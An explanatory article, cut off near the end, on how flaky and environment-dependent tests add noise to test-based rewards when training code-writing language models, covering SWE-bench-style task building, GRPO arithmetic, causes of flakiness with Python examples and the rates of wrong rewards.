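# Flaky and environment-dependent tests as noisy rewards in code training

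## What is a flaky test, and how does a test become a reward?

A flaky test is an automated software test that can both pass and fail on the same code. Each test is a small program that runs one part of a larger program and checks the result. Programmers collect tests in a test suite and rerun it after every change to find out whether the change broke something that used to work. This check is reliable only if the same test always gives the same result on the same code. *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014), the first extensive study of the subject, examined 201 code changes that probably fixed flaky tests in 51 open-source projects. It also includes a figure from Google, where flaky tests caused about 73,000 of the 1.6 million test failures on an average day.

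Such a failure mostly wastes a programmer's time on a fault that does not exist. But developers now also use test results to train language models that write code. In this training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. For code, the reward usually comes from a test suite. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the recent progress of software engineering agents (models that edit real projects by running commands) to this kind of training. A programmer who distrusts a failure can run the test again or read the code, but a simple training loop uses the result without checking it, so a flaky test can penalize the model for a correct solution.

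### A training task from start to finish

Most tasks for such agents come from the public history of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user opens an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. A developer responds with a "pull request", a proposed set of edits that often changes both the program and its tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 pairs of issues and pull requests from 12 Python projects into a benchmark, and the large training sets that followed have kept its basic design.

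One of those sets, *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), has 21,336 Python tasks. The paper prints a small one in full, from a project named typedflow. The code snapshot is the project as it stood just before a fix in December 2019. The issue text describes a new syntax that does not accept arguments correctly. The developers' fix, called the reference patch or gold patch, replaces a single line of code with two. A separate test patch adds one line to an existing test to check that a cache table has a "life" of exactly 1. The task also includes a recipe for the environment, which specifies Python 3.8, a list of packages, an installation command and a test command.

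The dataset's builders use the recipe to make a container image, a frozen copy of the system files, installed packages and source code. A computer can start any number of sandboxes from one image. Each sandbox is an isolated machine where the model works and the grader tests its code. Badertdinov and colleagues also record the exact version of every package after the first successful installation, because many Python projects don't specify exact versions and a newer package can break an old test.

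The builders then run the tests twice, first with only the test patch applied and then with the reference patch added. The first run, called the no-edit check, should produce at least one failure; otherwise a model could earn the reward by doing nothing. A test that fails on the first run and passes on the second is a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether a solution addresses the issue. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, which catches new breakage. The typedflow task has one fail-to-pass test. The average SWE-bench task has 120.8 tests, of which 9.1 are fail-to-pass, and the largest has 9,459 tests. The total depends partly on how much of the project's suite the builders run. Jimenez and colleagues ran the test files that the pull request had touched, whereas the SWE-rebench V2 pipeline always runs the whole suite to detect side effects elsewhere in the project.

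Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* that a passing reference patch validates only that one solution. The same test set-up may still reject a different patch that is just as good.

The model receives the issue text and the code snapshot, but not the test patch. It reads files, runs commands, edits the code and submits. The grader restores a clean snapshot, applies the test patch and the model's edits, runs the test command, and converts the printed output into a table of passes and failures. Jimenez and colleagues count the task as solved only if the table shows every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passing. A test missing from the output counts as failed.

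### From verdict to reward

Training needs a numerical reward, and the usual choice is 1 if the final patch passes the task's test suite and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit for passing all the tests but one. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule and then subtracts a penalty from attempts that take too many steps. Together AI used almost the same rule in 2025 to train its agent DeepSWE, but it ran a selected sample of the tests and gave them at most five minutes, compared with 30 in the official SWE-bench evaluation. A patch whose tests ran out of time received 0, the same as a patch that broke something.

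Contest-style problems, the other common source of training tasks for code, have a simpler test setup. *RefineRL* (2026) describes each problem as a written statement with public and private sets of input-output pairs. The model writes one self-contained program, which the grader runs on each private input. To pass, the program must produce the expected output every time, within limits on time and memory. There is no old project to install and usually no server or database to wait for, so the main thing that can vary between runs is speed. This variation can change the result for programs near the time limit, and it matters more when the reward depends on measured running times, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026). The better-known weakness of contest problems is the quality of their test cases. Contest platforms do not publish theirs, so dataset builders have to produce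 substitutes. According to *CodeContests+* (2025), substitutes with poor coverage let incorrect programs pass, while invalid inputs can make programs wrongly pass or wrongly fail.

In either setting, one reward on its own tells the training algorithm little, since a 0 may mean a poor attempt or merely a hard task. Trainers therefore let the model attempt each task several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Golubev and colleagues collected 10 per task and Together AI collected 8. The widely used algorithm GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, then compares each rollout with the others from the same task. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of rollout $i$ is

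$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A positive advantage means that the rollout did better than the group's average, and training makes its text more likely; a negative advantage has the opposite effect. The whole rollout shares one value. Every command and every edit in a long session gets the same push up or down.

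Suppose a model attempts a task four times and two of the four patches pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. This standard deviation uses the sum of squared deviations divided by the group size, 4, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention varies. Dividing by 3 instead would give advantages of about ±0.87, with the same signs.

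When rewards are only 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. If a share $p$ of the group passes, and $p$ is neither 0 nor 1, each passing rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failing rollout has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A rare success therefore gets a large advantage. For example, one pass in a group of four gets about +1.73, and the three failures get about −0.58 each. If all the rollouts pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Golubev and colleagues drop such groups from the update.

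The method works well enough to explain its popularity. In an experiment by Golubev and colleagues, a model with 72 billion parameters solved about 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, before this training. It reached 20% after a warm-up on its own successful attempts and 39% after reinforcement learning. However, the formula does not check whether a reward was deserved. *DeepSeekMath* itself listed this as a problem for future work, because existing algorithms rely fully on a reward signal whose accuracy can't be guaranteed. Golubev and colleagues name flaky tests as one source of noise in that signal.

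### Verdicts that change and verdicts that are wrong

Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) define a flaky test as one that can both pass and fail in repeated runs on the same software. For training tasks, the definition should also require that the runs take place in the same nominal environment, meaning the same container image with the same settings. The runs differ in something the settings do not fix, such as the order in which two processes finish.

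The flake rate of a test that should pass is the probability that it fails on a given run for reasons unrelated to the code. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) separates tests whose outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, like tosses of a biased coin, from tests whose outcomes depend on state left behind by earlier runs. A single flake rate is a fair description of the first kind, and ordinary statistics apply. A test of the second kind may pass a hundred times in a row and then fail until somebody resets the machine, so an average over those runs predicts very little about the next one.

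An environment-dependent test consistently gives one result in one environment and a different result in another. For example, a test that downloads a file passes on a machine with network access and fails on every run in a sandbox without it. Researchers do not always distinguish this kind of test from a flaky one. Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests*, use "environmental flaky tests" for any test that fails in one environment and passes in others, whether it fails there on every run or only on some. They ran the test suites of 116 JavaScript projects ten times under each of nine combinations of operating system and runtime version, and found failures that depended on the environment in 65 of the projects. Only five projects had flaky failures from other causes.

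Repeated runs can expose a flaky test, but repeated runs in a single environment cannot expose an environment-dependent test that always gives the same result there. This matters for training because environments differ between the day the builders validate a task and the day a model trains on it. Ding and colleagues list what the result depends on besides the tests: the image, the program that fetches dependencies, the network, and the limits on processor, memory and time.

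A test can also be wrong in the same way on every run and every machine. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem but uses another function name crashes on import every time. OpenAI had engineers review the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of these, the tests required implementation details like this name, and another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the task description left out. These shares do not carry over to the full benchmark, because the 138 were its harder tasks.

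Tests can be too weak as well as too specific. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* is OpenAI's later audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers most often chose low coverage as the main fault, meaning that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI's automated pipeline put that share at 4.1%. Tests with either fault give consistent results, so a pipeline that only reruns the reference patch will miss them, and someone has to compare the test with the issue to find them.

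Whatever the cause, a reward can be wrong in two ways. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of learning from noisy rewards, defines a false negative as a correct solution that receives zero or negative reward, and a false positive as an incorrect solution that receives a positive reward. Writers on software testing often use the terms the other way round, because to them a "positive" is an alarm. The `get_annotation` test produces a false negative for every correct patch that uses another name. A flaky test can produce a false negative for one patch and the right reward for an identical patch a minute later.

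### A running example

An invented task can illustrate the arithmetic of flakiness. It comes from a Python repository and has 40 listed tests, about a third of the SWE-bench average. Two are fail-to-pass tests for the bug in the issue, and 38 are pass-to-pass tests for the rest of the project. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if all 40 pass and 0 otherwise. One of the pass-to-pass tests is flaky, with a flake rate of 0.05, meaning it fails 5% of the time on correct code. Its failures are independent from one run to the next, like coin flips. The other 39 tests always pass on correct code.

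## What makes a verdict change when the code does not?

If the code and the container image stay the same, a different test result has to come from something they do not fix, such as the machine's speed, the time of day, a remote server's response, the random numbers the program draws, or state left behind by an earlier test. Researchers mostly sort these causes into the ten categories that Luo and colleagues drew up in 2014, and later studies have added a few more. The short Python tests below show the main causes. Some are invented, and others are simplified from tests in real projects.

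### Waits, threads and clocks

Programs often start a slow piece of work, such as launching a server, and carry on without waiting for it to finish. Programmers call such work asynchronous. A test has to wait for the result before checking it, and the easiest way is to pause for a fixed time:

```python
def test_server_starts():
    server = launch_in_background()
    time.sleep(2)                     # seconds
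    assert server.is_online()
```

Some tests start a server and pause for two seconds before using it. The server is usually ready by then, but on a slow or busy machine it may need longer, and the test fails even though the server works. Luo and colleagues describe a test like this in the database HBase, whose developers later replaced the pause with a call that returns once the server responds. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021) includes a test with a much shorter wait, which gives a background call 0.01 seconds.

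Threads are parts of one program that run at the same time and share memory. The operating system decides when each thread gets the processor, and that timing differs from run to run.

```python
def deposit(account):
    old = account.balance
    write_log(old)                    # the other thread may run here
    account.balance = old + 1

def test_two_deposits():
    account = Account(balance=0)
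    run_in_two_threads(deposit, account)
    assert account.balance == 2
```

If one deposit finishes before the other starts, the balance is 2. If both threads read the old balance of 0 before either writes a new one, both write 1 and the test fails. This race is a bug in the program, so the test should fail. Luo and colleagues traced 10 of their 32 thread problems to the program rather than the test. Across all causes, 24% of the fixes they studied changed the program, and nearly all of those repaired a real bug. For a training task, it makes little difference whether the fault is in the program or the test, because the bug was already in the code snapshot and fixing it is not part of the issue given to the model.

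Clocks cause trouble when a test compares two moments:

```python
def test_same_output():
    first = save_with_timestamp("Hello")
    second = save_with_timestamp("Hello")
    assert first == second
```

A test that saves the same data twice and expects identical outputs can flake if each output includes the current time to the nearest second. If the two saves are 10 milliseconds apart, a new second begins between them about once in a hundred runs, so the flake rate is about 0.01. Rafi, Sumon and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures*, describe a test like this from the Java library Commons Collections. They made it fail on every run by inserting a two-second pause between the saves.

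Dates and time zones behave differently:

```python
def test_licence():
    assert date.today() < date(2026, 1, 1)

def test_time_zero():
    assert datetime.fromtimestamp(0).year == 1970
```

`test_licence` passed every day until the end of 2025 and has failed every day since. `test_time_zero` converts the moment from which computers count time, midnight on 1 January 1970 in Greenwich, into local time. It passes on a machine set to universal time and fails on one set to New York time, where it was still 1969. Both tests are environment-dependent rather than flaky. Expired dates are a hazard for training tasks, which often pair years-old code with the current date.

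### Networks, random numbers and unordered data

A test that contacts a remote service depends on a machine that the developers may not control:

```python
def test_find_city():
    result = look_up_online("Berlin", timeout=10)
    assert result.ok
```

Gruber and colleagues found a test of this kind in a library that looks up the coordinates of addresses. The test failed when the online service took more than ten seconds to respond. Such tests can fail on most runs. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading site's test that waited for live price data. On one version of the code, the test failed 44 times and passed 3 times.

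Random numbers make a test flaky when its author overlooks a possible value:

```python
def test_shuffle():
    deck = Deck(cards=52)
    before = deck.top
    deck.shuffle()
    assert deck.top != before
```

A test that expects a shuffle to change the top card of a deck will fail once in 52 runs on average, a flake rate of about 0.019, because a fair shuffle sometimes leaves the same card on top. This example comes from a Python library for card games. Random number generators start from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The failure is therefore intermittent only if nobody sets the seed. Some testing tools draw random inputs on purpose to search for bugs, and Gruber and colleagues note that such a tool may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next.

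Collections such as sets have no guaranteed order, but it is easy to write a test as if they had:

```python
def test_tags():
    tags = {"red", "green"}
    assert list(tags) == ["red", "green"]
```

Python places items in a set according to their hashes, which are numbers computed from the items. Since version 3.3, it has mixed a random seed into the hashes of text strings for security, and the seed stays the same until the process ends. A test that depends on the order of strings in a set can therefore pass a hundred times in one Python process and fail in the next.

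File listings are a similar case:

```python
def test_unpack():
    unpack("archive.zip", into="out")
    assert os.listdir("out") == ["a.txt", "b.txt"]
```

`os.listdir` returns names in whatever order the file system supplies them, which is often stable on one machine but different on another. Gruber and colleagues found a test that depended on this order in an archive library and noted that it fitted three of their categories, so counts of causes depend partly on the labeller's judgement.

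Floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, are another source of variation. The computer rounds after every operation, so how a sum is grouped can change its last digit. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

```python
def test_total():
    assert parallel_sum([0.1, 0.2, 0.3]) == 0.6
```

The test is flaky if `parallel_sum` adds partial results in the order its threads finish. Gruber and colleagues left this category out of their study because Python's own arithmetic always gives the same answer. Numerical libraries can still use different instructions on different processors, which makes an exact comparison environment-dependent.

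A verdict can also change when a program runs out of memory or database connections because it never releases them, or when a disk fills up. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (Gruber and Fraser, 2022) adds three causes that earlier studies had missed: variables that a program reads before setting them, differences between compilers, and undocumented changes to other people's software.

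### Tests that depend on other tests

Tests in one suite often share memory, files or a database. If a test changes something shared and does not restore it, the result of a later test can change:

```python
settings = {"currency": "EUR"}

def test_switch_currency():           # polluter
    settings["currency"] = "USD"
    assert price_label(5) == "5 USD"

def test_default_label():             # victim
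    assert price_label(5) == "5 EUR"
```

`test_default_label` passes on its own or when it runs first, and fails after `test_switch_currency`. The literature calls the test that leaves the change behind a polluter and the test that fails because of it a victim. The opposite dependence also occurs, where a test only passes if another has prepared the ground:

```python
def test_create_table():              # state-setter
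    db.execute("CREATE TABLE users (name TEXT)")

def test_add_user():                  # brittle
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES ('Ann')")
    assert db.count("users") == 1
```

`test_add_user` fails when run alone because the table does not exist. Researchers call such a test brittle. Gruber and colleagues ran their order-dependent Python tests one at a time and found 3,168 victims, which passed alone, and 738 brittle tests, which failed alone. They could not analyse another 555.

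A test can also pass the first time and fail when the same process runs it again, because the first run left behind changed state, such as a counter that it didn't reset to zero. Rafi and colleagues reproduced 125 Java tests of this type.

An order-dependent test gives the same result every time as long as the order stays fixed, but upgrading a tool can change the order and, with it, the result. Luo and colleagues mention that the move from Java 6 to Java 7 changed the order in which a popular testing tool found the tests in a file. Running only part of the suite, as was done for SWE-bench, has a similar effect, because a brittle test fails if the selection omits the test that sets up the state it needs.

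### Why studies rank the causes differently

Luo and colleagues searched commit messages from the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many large Java projects, for "intermit" or "flak". They found 486 distinct fixes of flaky tests, inspected 201 and could determine the cause for 161. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript*, Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed (2022) ran a similar search on the 40 most popular JavaScript projects on GitHub and classified 358 changes. In *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub*, Schroeder, Phan and Chen (2025) have so far examined 53 fixed tests.

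Gruber and colleagues ran the test suites of 22,352 Python projects, containing 876,186 tests, 400 times each, half in a fixed order and half in random orders. They found 7,571 flaky tests. Of these, 59% changed their result only when the order changed. Another 28% gave the same result throughout a batch of 20 consecutive runs on one machine and the opposite result in another batch, which the team attributed to infrastructure problems such as a package that failed to install. The team classified 100 of the remaining 952 tests (13%) by hand, each from a different project.

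The table gives each cause's percentage share. The Python column covers only the sample of 100, so it leaves out order dependence and infrastructure.

| Cause | Apache fixes | JavaScript fixes | Rust fixes | Python reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting too briefly | 46 | 20 | 34 | 3 |
| Threads | 20 | 21 | 25 | 3 |
| Network | 6 | 13 | 9 | 42 |
| Randomness | 2 | not listed | 6 | 37 |
| Clocks and dates | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

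Test order accounts for another 12% of the Apache fixes and is not among the categories of the Rust study.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Researchers who search for fixes find only the flaky tests that bothered a developer enough to repair them and mention it. Order-dependent tests seldom cause trouble while the order stays the same, but researchers who shuffle the suite find many of them. Gruber and Fraser later raised the same objection to counting fixes. In their survey of 335 professional developers, the most commonly reported cause was problems with concurrency (work that runs at the same time), which agrees with the fix-based studies about what developers notice.

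The dataset of Rafi and colleagues shows the same effect within one language. Of 63 reproducible Java tests from developers' reports, 36 depended on timing and 14 on an order that Java does not guarantee, such as that of a set. Of 1,052 from a collection built largely with detection tools, 805 depended on unguaranteed order and none were categorized as timing-dependent. One of the standard tools reshuffles unordered collections, so it is good at finding this fault.

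A single cause can also make many tests flaky, since one polluter can have many victims and one broken connection can fail a whole file of tests. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, grouped 810 flaky tests by whether they failed in the same runs. Three quarters belonged to a cluster, and the average cluster had 13.5 tests. The tests behind the 59% figure for order dependence may therefore come from far fewer separate mistakes.

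The projects differ as well as the languages. HBase and Hadoop, two of the largest contributors to the Apache sample, coordinate many servers and often have to wait for them. Many of the Python projects are small libraries, with a median of three tests. In the JavaScript search, 467 of the 735 matching changes came from Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on many operating systems. This probably explains why 18% of the classified causes concerned a particular operating system, whereas Luo and colleagues found that 96% of their flaky tests did not depend on the platform. Rust's standard library randomizes the order of its hash tables, so a test that relies on this order tends to fail early, while its author is still working on it.

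For training tasks, the Python reruns are probably the better guide, because a dataset builder also runs whole suites, including tests that no developer has reported. But the builder normally keeps the test order fixed, which hides most of the 59% that depend on order. The causes most likely to remain are networks, randomness and infrastructure, and large server projects probably have more timing problems than the Python sample. Recent evidence from bigger applications also points to networks. Gültekin and colleagues searched build logs from early 2026 for tests that operate a complete web application through a browser, and found 86 that had both passed and failed on the same code. They attributed 27% of these to network or external services, and could not determine a cause for 58% from the test code and the log.

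### How common are flaky tests?

In the Python study, 0.86% of tests were flaky and 4.5% of projects had at least one flaky test. Gruber and Fraser report that research studies typically find about 0.5% to 1% of tests to be flaky. Gültekin and colleagues report 2% to 4% for datasets that label tests by rerunning them, but the builders of these datasets mostly chose projects already known to have flaky tests. In one such dataset, running each test suite 10,000 times exposed 802 flaky tests out of about 21,700.

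Even at the Python study's rate of 0.86%, flaky tests would affect many training tasks. An average SWE-bench task has about 121 tests, so about one test per task would be flaky on average. But flaky tests are concentrated in a minority of projects, so most tasks would have none and some would have several.

Figures from companies are higher, partly because their tests involve larger systems. At Google, according to Gruber and Fraser, almost 16% of tests show some flakiness, but only 1.5% of test runs give a flaky result, because most flaky tests pass most of the time. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) cites a GitHub report that in 2020 one in eleven code changes had at least one failed build (an automated run that compiles and tests the project) because of a flaky test. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*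 (2026) cites an analysis of 142,387 automated jobs in 81 industrial projects, where developers had rerun 11% of the jobs that succeeded. Such numbers include failures unrelated to tests, since a build can also break while downloading a package.

The best recent counts of flaky tests come from *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), for which Berndt, Bach and colleagues ran the existing tests of four database systems 30 times each. They found 13 flaky tests among 19,947 in SAP HANA, a commercial product, and 13 among 2,127 in the open-source MySQL. They found none among more than 600,000 tests in SQLite and DuckDB, although this total counts the same test again for each database configuration. Thirty runs miss flaky tests that rarely fail, so these counts are lower limits.

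Flaky tests tend to stay flaky. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) identified 62 flaky tests across 23 releases of the quantum computing library Qiskit Terra, and 52 of them were flaky in more than one release. Several training tasks from the same project can therefore include the same flaky test. Flakiness can also depend on where the test runs. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) examines tests in the cloud software OpenStack that are flaky in some projects and stable in others.

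### Tests written by language models

Language models now write tests as well as programs, and dataset builders can use those tests for grading. *CoverUp* (2024), which presents a tool for generating Python tests, includes a good example of how a model can go wrong. The program under test assigns a person a random blood type. The model wrote a test to check that the result was valid, but it did not have the program's list of valid names and spelled type O with a zero:

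```python
def test_blood_type():
    valid = ["0-", "0+", "A-", "A+", "B-", "B+", "AB-", "AB+"]
    assert random_person().blood_type in valid
```

If all eight types are equally likely, the test fails a quarter of the time. CoverUp runs each new test several times and sends any failure back to the model to correct.

Berndt and colleagues made the first dedicated study of flakiness in tests written by language models. They gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large the existing test files of four databases (SAP HANA, MySQL, DuckDB and SQLite), asked for additional tests, and ran each new test 30 times in containers. Across both models, 115 of the new tests were flaky. SAP HANA had 11 among about 3,450 passing tests, and MySQL had 5 among about 1,100. The other 99 were for DuckDB and SQLite, whose existing tests had shown no flakiness.

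The most common mistake, in 72 of the 115, was to assume that the database returns rows in a particular order. A query in SQL, the standard database language, may return its rows in any order unless it includes a sorting instruction. The models left that instruction out and then compared the rows with a list in a fixed order.

Berndt and colleagues conclude that generated tests are slightly more likely to be flaky than existing ones, but the evidence for a difference in skill between models and people is weak. GPT-4o's tests for MySQL were flaky less often than the existing tests, and most of the counts are tiny. The existing tests have also been in use for years, so developers have had time to repair the flaky ones. Luo and colleagues found that 78% of flaky tests were flaky when first written, so the fair comparison would be with new tests written by people. Both models studied date from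 2024, and unlike present-day agents, neither could run its tests before submitting them.

In a second experiment, which gave a firmer result, the researchers added a line to the existing C++ tests that made them pass or fail on a coin toss, then asked the models for new tests as before. The models copied this line into about two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL. They had already copied real faults too. For example, nine flaky tests for one SAP HANA file reused a helper function that increments a counter and never resets it. Showing a model a project's flaky tests as examples is therefore likely to produce more flaky tests.

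### What a container removes and what it leaves

A container image fixes the files and packages, and starting a fresh container for each run clears whatever the previous run left on disk. But the container still uses the host machine's processor, clock and network, and an ordinary image doesn't set the seeds of random number generators. Berndt and colleagues ran their C++ tests one at a time in separate containers with fixed resources, and still found flaky tests.

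Tests with short waits or unseeded random numbers behave roughly like the flaky test in the running example, failing independently from run to run. An order-dependent test has a flake rate of 0 in one order and 1 in another. A test with an expiring date changes its verdict once, when the date passes, and does not change back.

The table assumes that every run starts a fresh container from the same image.

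| Cause | Effect of the container | When the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting too briefly | Leaves it | From run to run, and more often on a slow or busy machine |
| Thread race | Leaves it | From run to run |
| Two clock readings that must match | Leaves it | From run to run |
| Expired date | Leaves it, because the clock is the host's | Only on a later date |
| Time zone | Removes it if the image sets the zone | Only under another zone setting |
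| Network call | Leaves it | From run to run with access; fails every time without it |
| Unseeded random numbers | Leaves it | From run to run |
| Hash and set order | Leaves it unless the settings fix the hash seed | From one process to the next |
| File-listing order | Reduces it, but the host's file system can still matter | Mostly when the file system changes |
| Floating-point sum across threads | Leaves it | From run to run |
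| Floating-point result that depends on the processor | Fixes the library version but not the processor | Only on different hardware |
| Polluter and victim, or brittle test | Clears leftovers from earlier runs but not from earlier tests in the same run | Only when the order or selection of tests changes |
| Package version or operating system | Removes most of it | Only when somebody rebuilds the image or uses another system |

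## How does an unstable test become a wrong reward?

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a solution is rewarded only if it passes every test, so a single flaky test can decide the whole reward. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule a standard recipe for training software engineering agents. The rule makes sense when tests are stable, because a good fix shouldn't break other parts of the project, but each unstable test gives a correct solution another chance to fail.

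### How small flake rates add up

Suppose a task has $n$ tests, and each fails on correct code with probability $f$, independently of the others. A correct solution passes one test with probability $1-f$ and all of them with probability $(1-f)^n$. The probability of a false negative is therefore

$$P(\text{false negative}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With 40 tests and a flake rate of 0.5% per test, the probability that a correct solution passes every test is $0.995^{40}$, or about 0.82, so the grader rejects about 18% of correct solutions. Multiplying the number of tests by the flake rate gives a quick estimate, here 20%, which is close as long as the product is small.

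If the tests have different flake rates, the chance that a correct solution passes is the product of all the $1-f_i$. In the running example, 39 of these factors are 1 and one is 0.95, so the grader rejects 5% of correct solutions. Forty tests that each fail once in 200 runs would reject more correct solutions than one test that fails once in 20. Long test suites need very low flake rates. At a flake rate of 0.1% per test, the grader would reject 11% of correct solutions to the average SWE-bench task, which has about 121 tests. For the largest task, with 9,459 tests, a rate of 0.01% would reject 61%.

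The formula predates this kind of training. *FlakiMe* (Cordy, Rwemalika and colleagues, 2019) applied it to automated program repair, in which a tool generates many candidate patches and keeps those that pass all the tests. The paper also introduced software that makes any test fail at a chosen rate. When every test failed 5% of the time, one repair tool could no longer produce any patch for half of the programs studied. The formula predicts roughly this for long test suites, since 40 tests that each flake 5% of the time would reject 87% of correct patches.

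*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* applies the same formula to infrastructure failures, where $f$ is the probability that the remote service running the tests returns no usable result for a test. The table gives the probability that a correct program is missing at least one result, at four values of $f$.

| Number of tests | Rate 0.01% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.5% | Rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
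| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.3% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.0% | 45.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 86.7% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 13.9% | 52.9% | 95.2% |

A missing result becomes a false negative only if the trainer counts it as a failure. This project avoided doing that for its correctness tests. The paper estimates that a rate of 0.1% with 150 tests would affect 45,000 to 66,000 programs over one training run.

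### Where independence fails

Real tests often fail together. Parry and colleagues report that two login tests in the Java project Ambari failed in the same 8 of 10,000 runs, each time because a server refused the connection. They found 45 clusters of tests that failed together, and networking problems contributed to 25 of them. One cluster, in the storage system Alluxio, contained 113 tests. The pattern also occurs in industry. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) examines 127 issue reports from SAP HANA, each linked to several tests.

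Tests that fail together reject fewer correct solutions than the formula predicts. If 13 tests each have a flake rate of 0.5% and always fail in the same runs, they reject 0.5% of correct solutions, compared with 6.3% if they were independent. For 40 tests at 0.5%, the rate can be anywhere from 0.5%, if they all fail together, to 20%, if no two ever fail in the same run. The 18% predicted by assuming independence is near the top of that range, so it is best read as a pessimistic estimate.

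A single flake rate for all tests is a simplification too. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* measured the failure rates of its 62 flaky tests over 10,000 runs each. More than half failed in at most 0.1% of runs, but 13 failed in more than 10%, and three of those failed almost every time. A dataset builder would probably notice a test that almost always fails, because the reference patch would fail it. The flaky tests left in a finished dataset are therefore more likely to be ones that seldom fail.

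### Why flakiness mostly punishes correct solutions

One false failure is enough to reject a correct solution, but a wrong solution is rewarded only if every test that should catch it passes by chance. If $m$ tests should catch it and each independently passes by mistake with probability $g$, the probability of a false positive is $g^m$. With two such tests and $g$ = 5%, that is 0.25%, whereas two tests that each fail 5% of the time on correct code reject 9.75% of correct solutions. A flaky result on a wrong solution usually doesn't change the reward, because it was already 0.

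Ding and colleagues found false negatives of this kind while rerunning patches from SWE-Bench Pro. The reference patch for one Go task crashed in one of three runs under the same settings, and two other patches that the benchmark had accepted also failed intermittently with the same crash.

False positives are common in training data, but mostly because tests are incomplete rather than unstable. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of Python training tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a small program demonstrated that it had broken something. By this strict rule, 26.1% were wrong. The existing tests did not cover the damage, so most of these patches would presumably pass again on every rerun.

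### How a flake can reward a wrong solution

The main risk is a fail-to-pass test that sometimes passes on the unfixed code. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reported a flaky test in Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, and explained that if the test that demonstrates a bug is flaky, a repair tool may accept a patch that fixes nothing.

This is most likely when the bug is intermittent. The test with two simultaneous deposits, for example, fails only when the two threads interleave in certain ways. Suppose it fails on the unfixed program in 70% of runs. It will probably pass the no-edit check, but an agent that only edits a comment will earn the reward 30% of the time. If eight rollouts all leave the bug in place, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets a reward of 1.

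Ding and colleagues may have seen a real case of this. A Python patch that the benchmark had officially rejected failed eight of nine runs under identical settings and passed the other. They did not isolate the cause, and an official rejection doesn't prove that a patch is wrong.

A flaky test can also create a task with no bug in it. Zhang and colleagues point out that dataset builders usually rely on two runs, one without the reference patch and one with it. A flaky test can produce the expected results by chance. If its flake rate is $f$ on both versions of the code, it fails the first run and passes the second with probability $f(1-f)$. The flaky test in the running example has a 4.75% chance of doing this, and the builder would then list it as fail-to-pass. In 90.25% of cases it passes both runs and is listed as pass-to-pass. In the remaining 5% it fails with the reference patch applied,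 so it belongs on neither list.

The wrong label hardly matters in the running example, because the task has two genuine fail-to-pass tests and the flaky test must pass in any case. It matters when the flaky test is the only one that seems to demonstrate a bug. If a builder processes 10,000 pull requests that only tidy the code, and each project has one test with a 5% flake rate, about 475 of the pull requests would pass the check, even though none should become a task.

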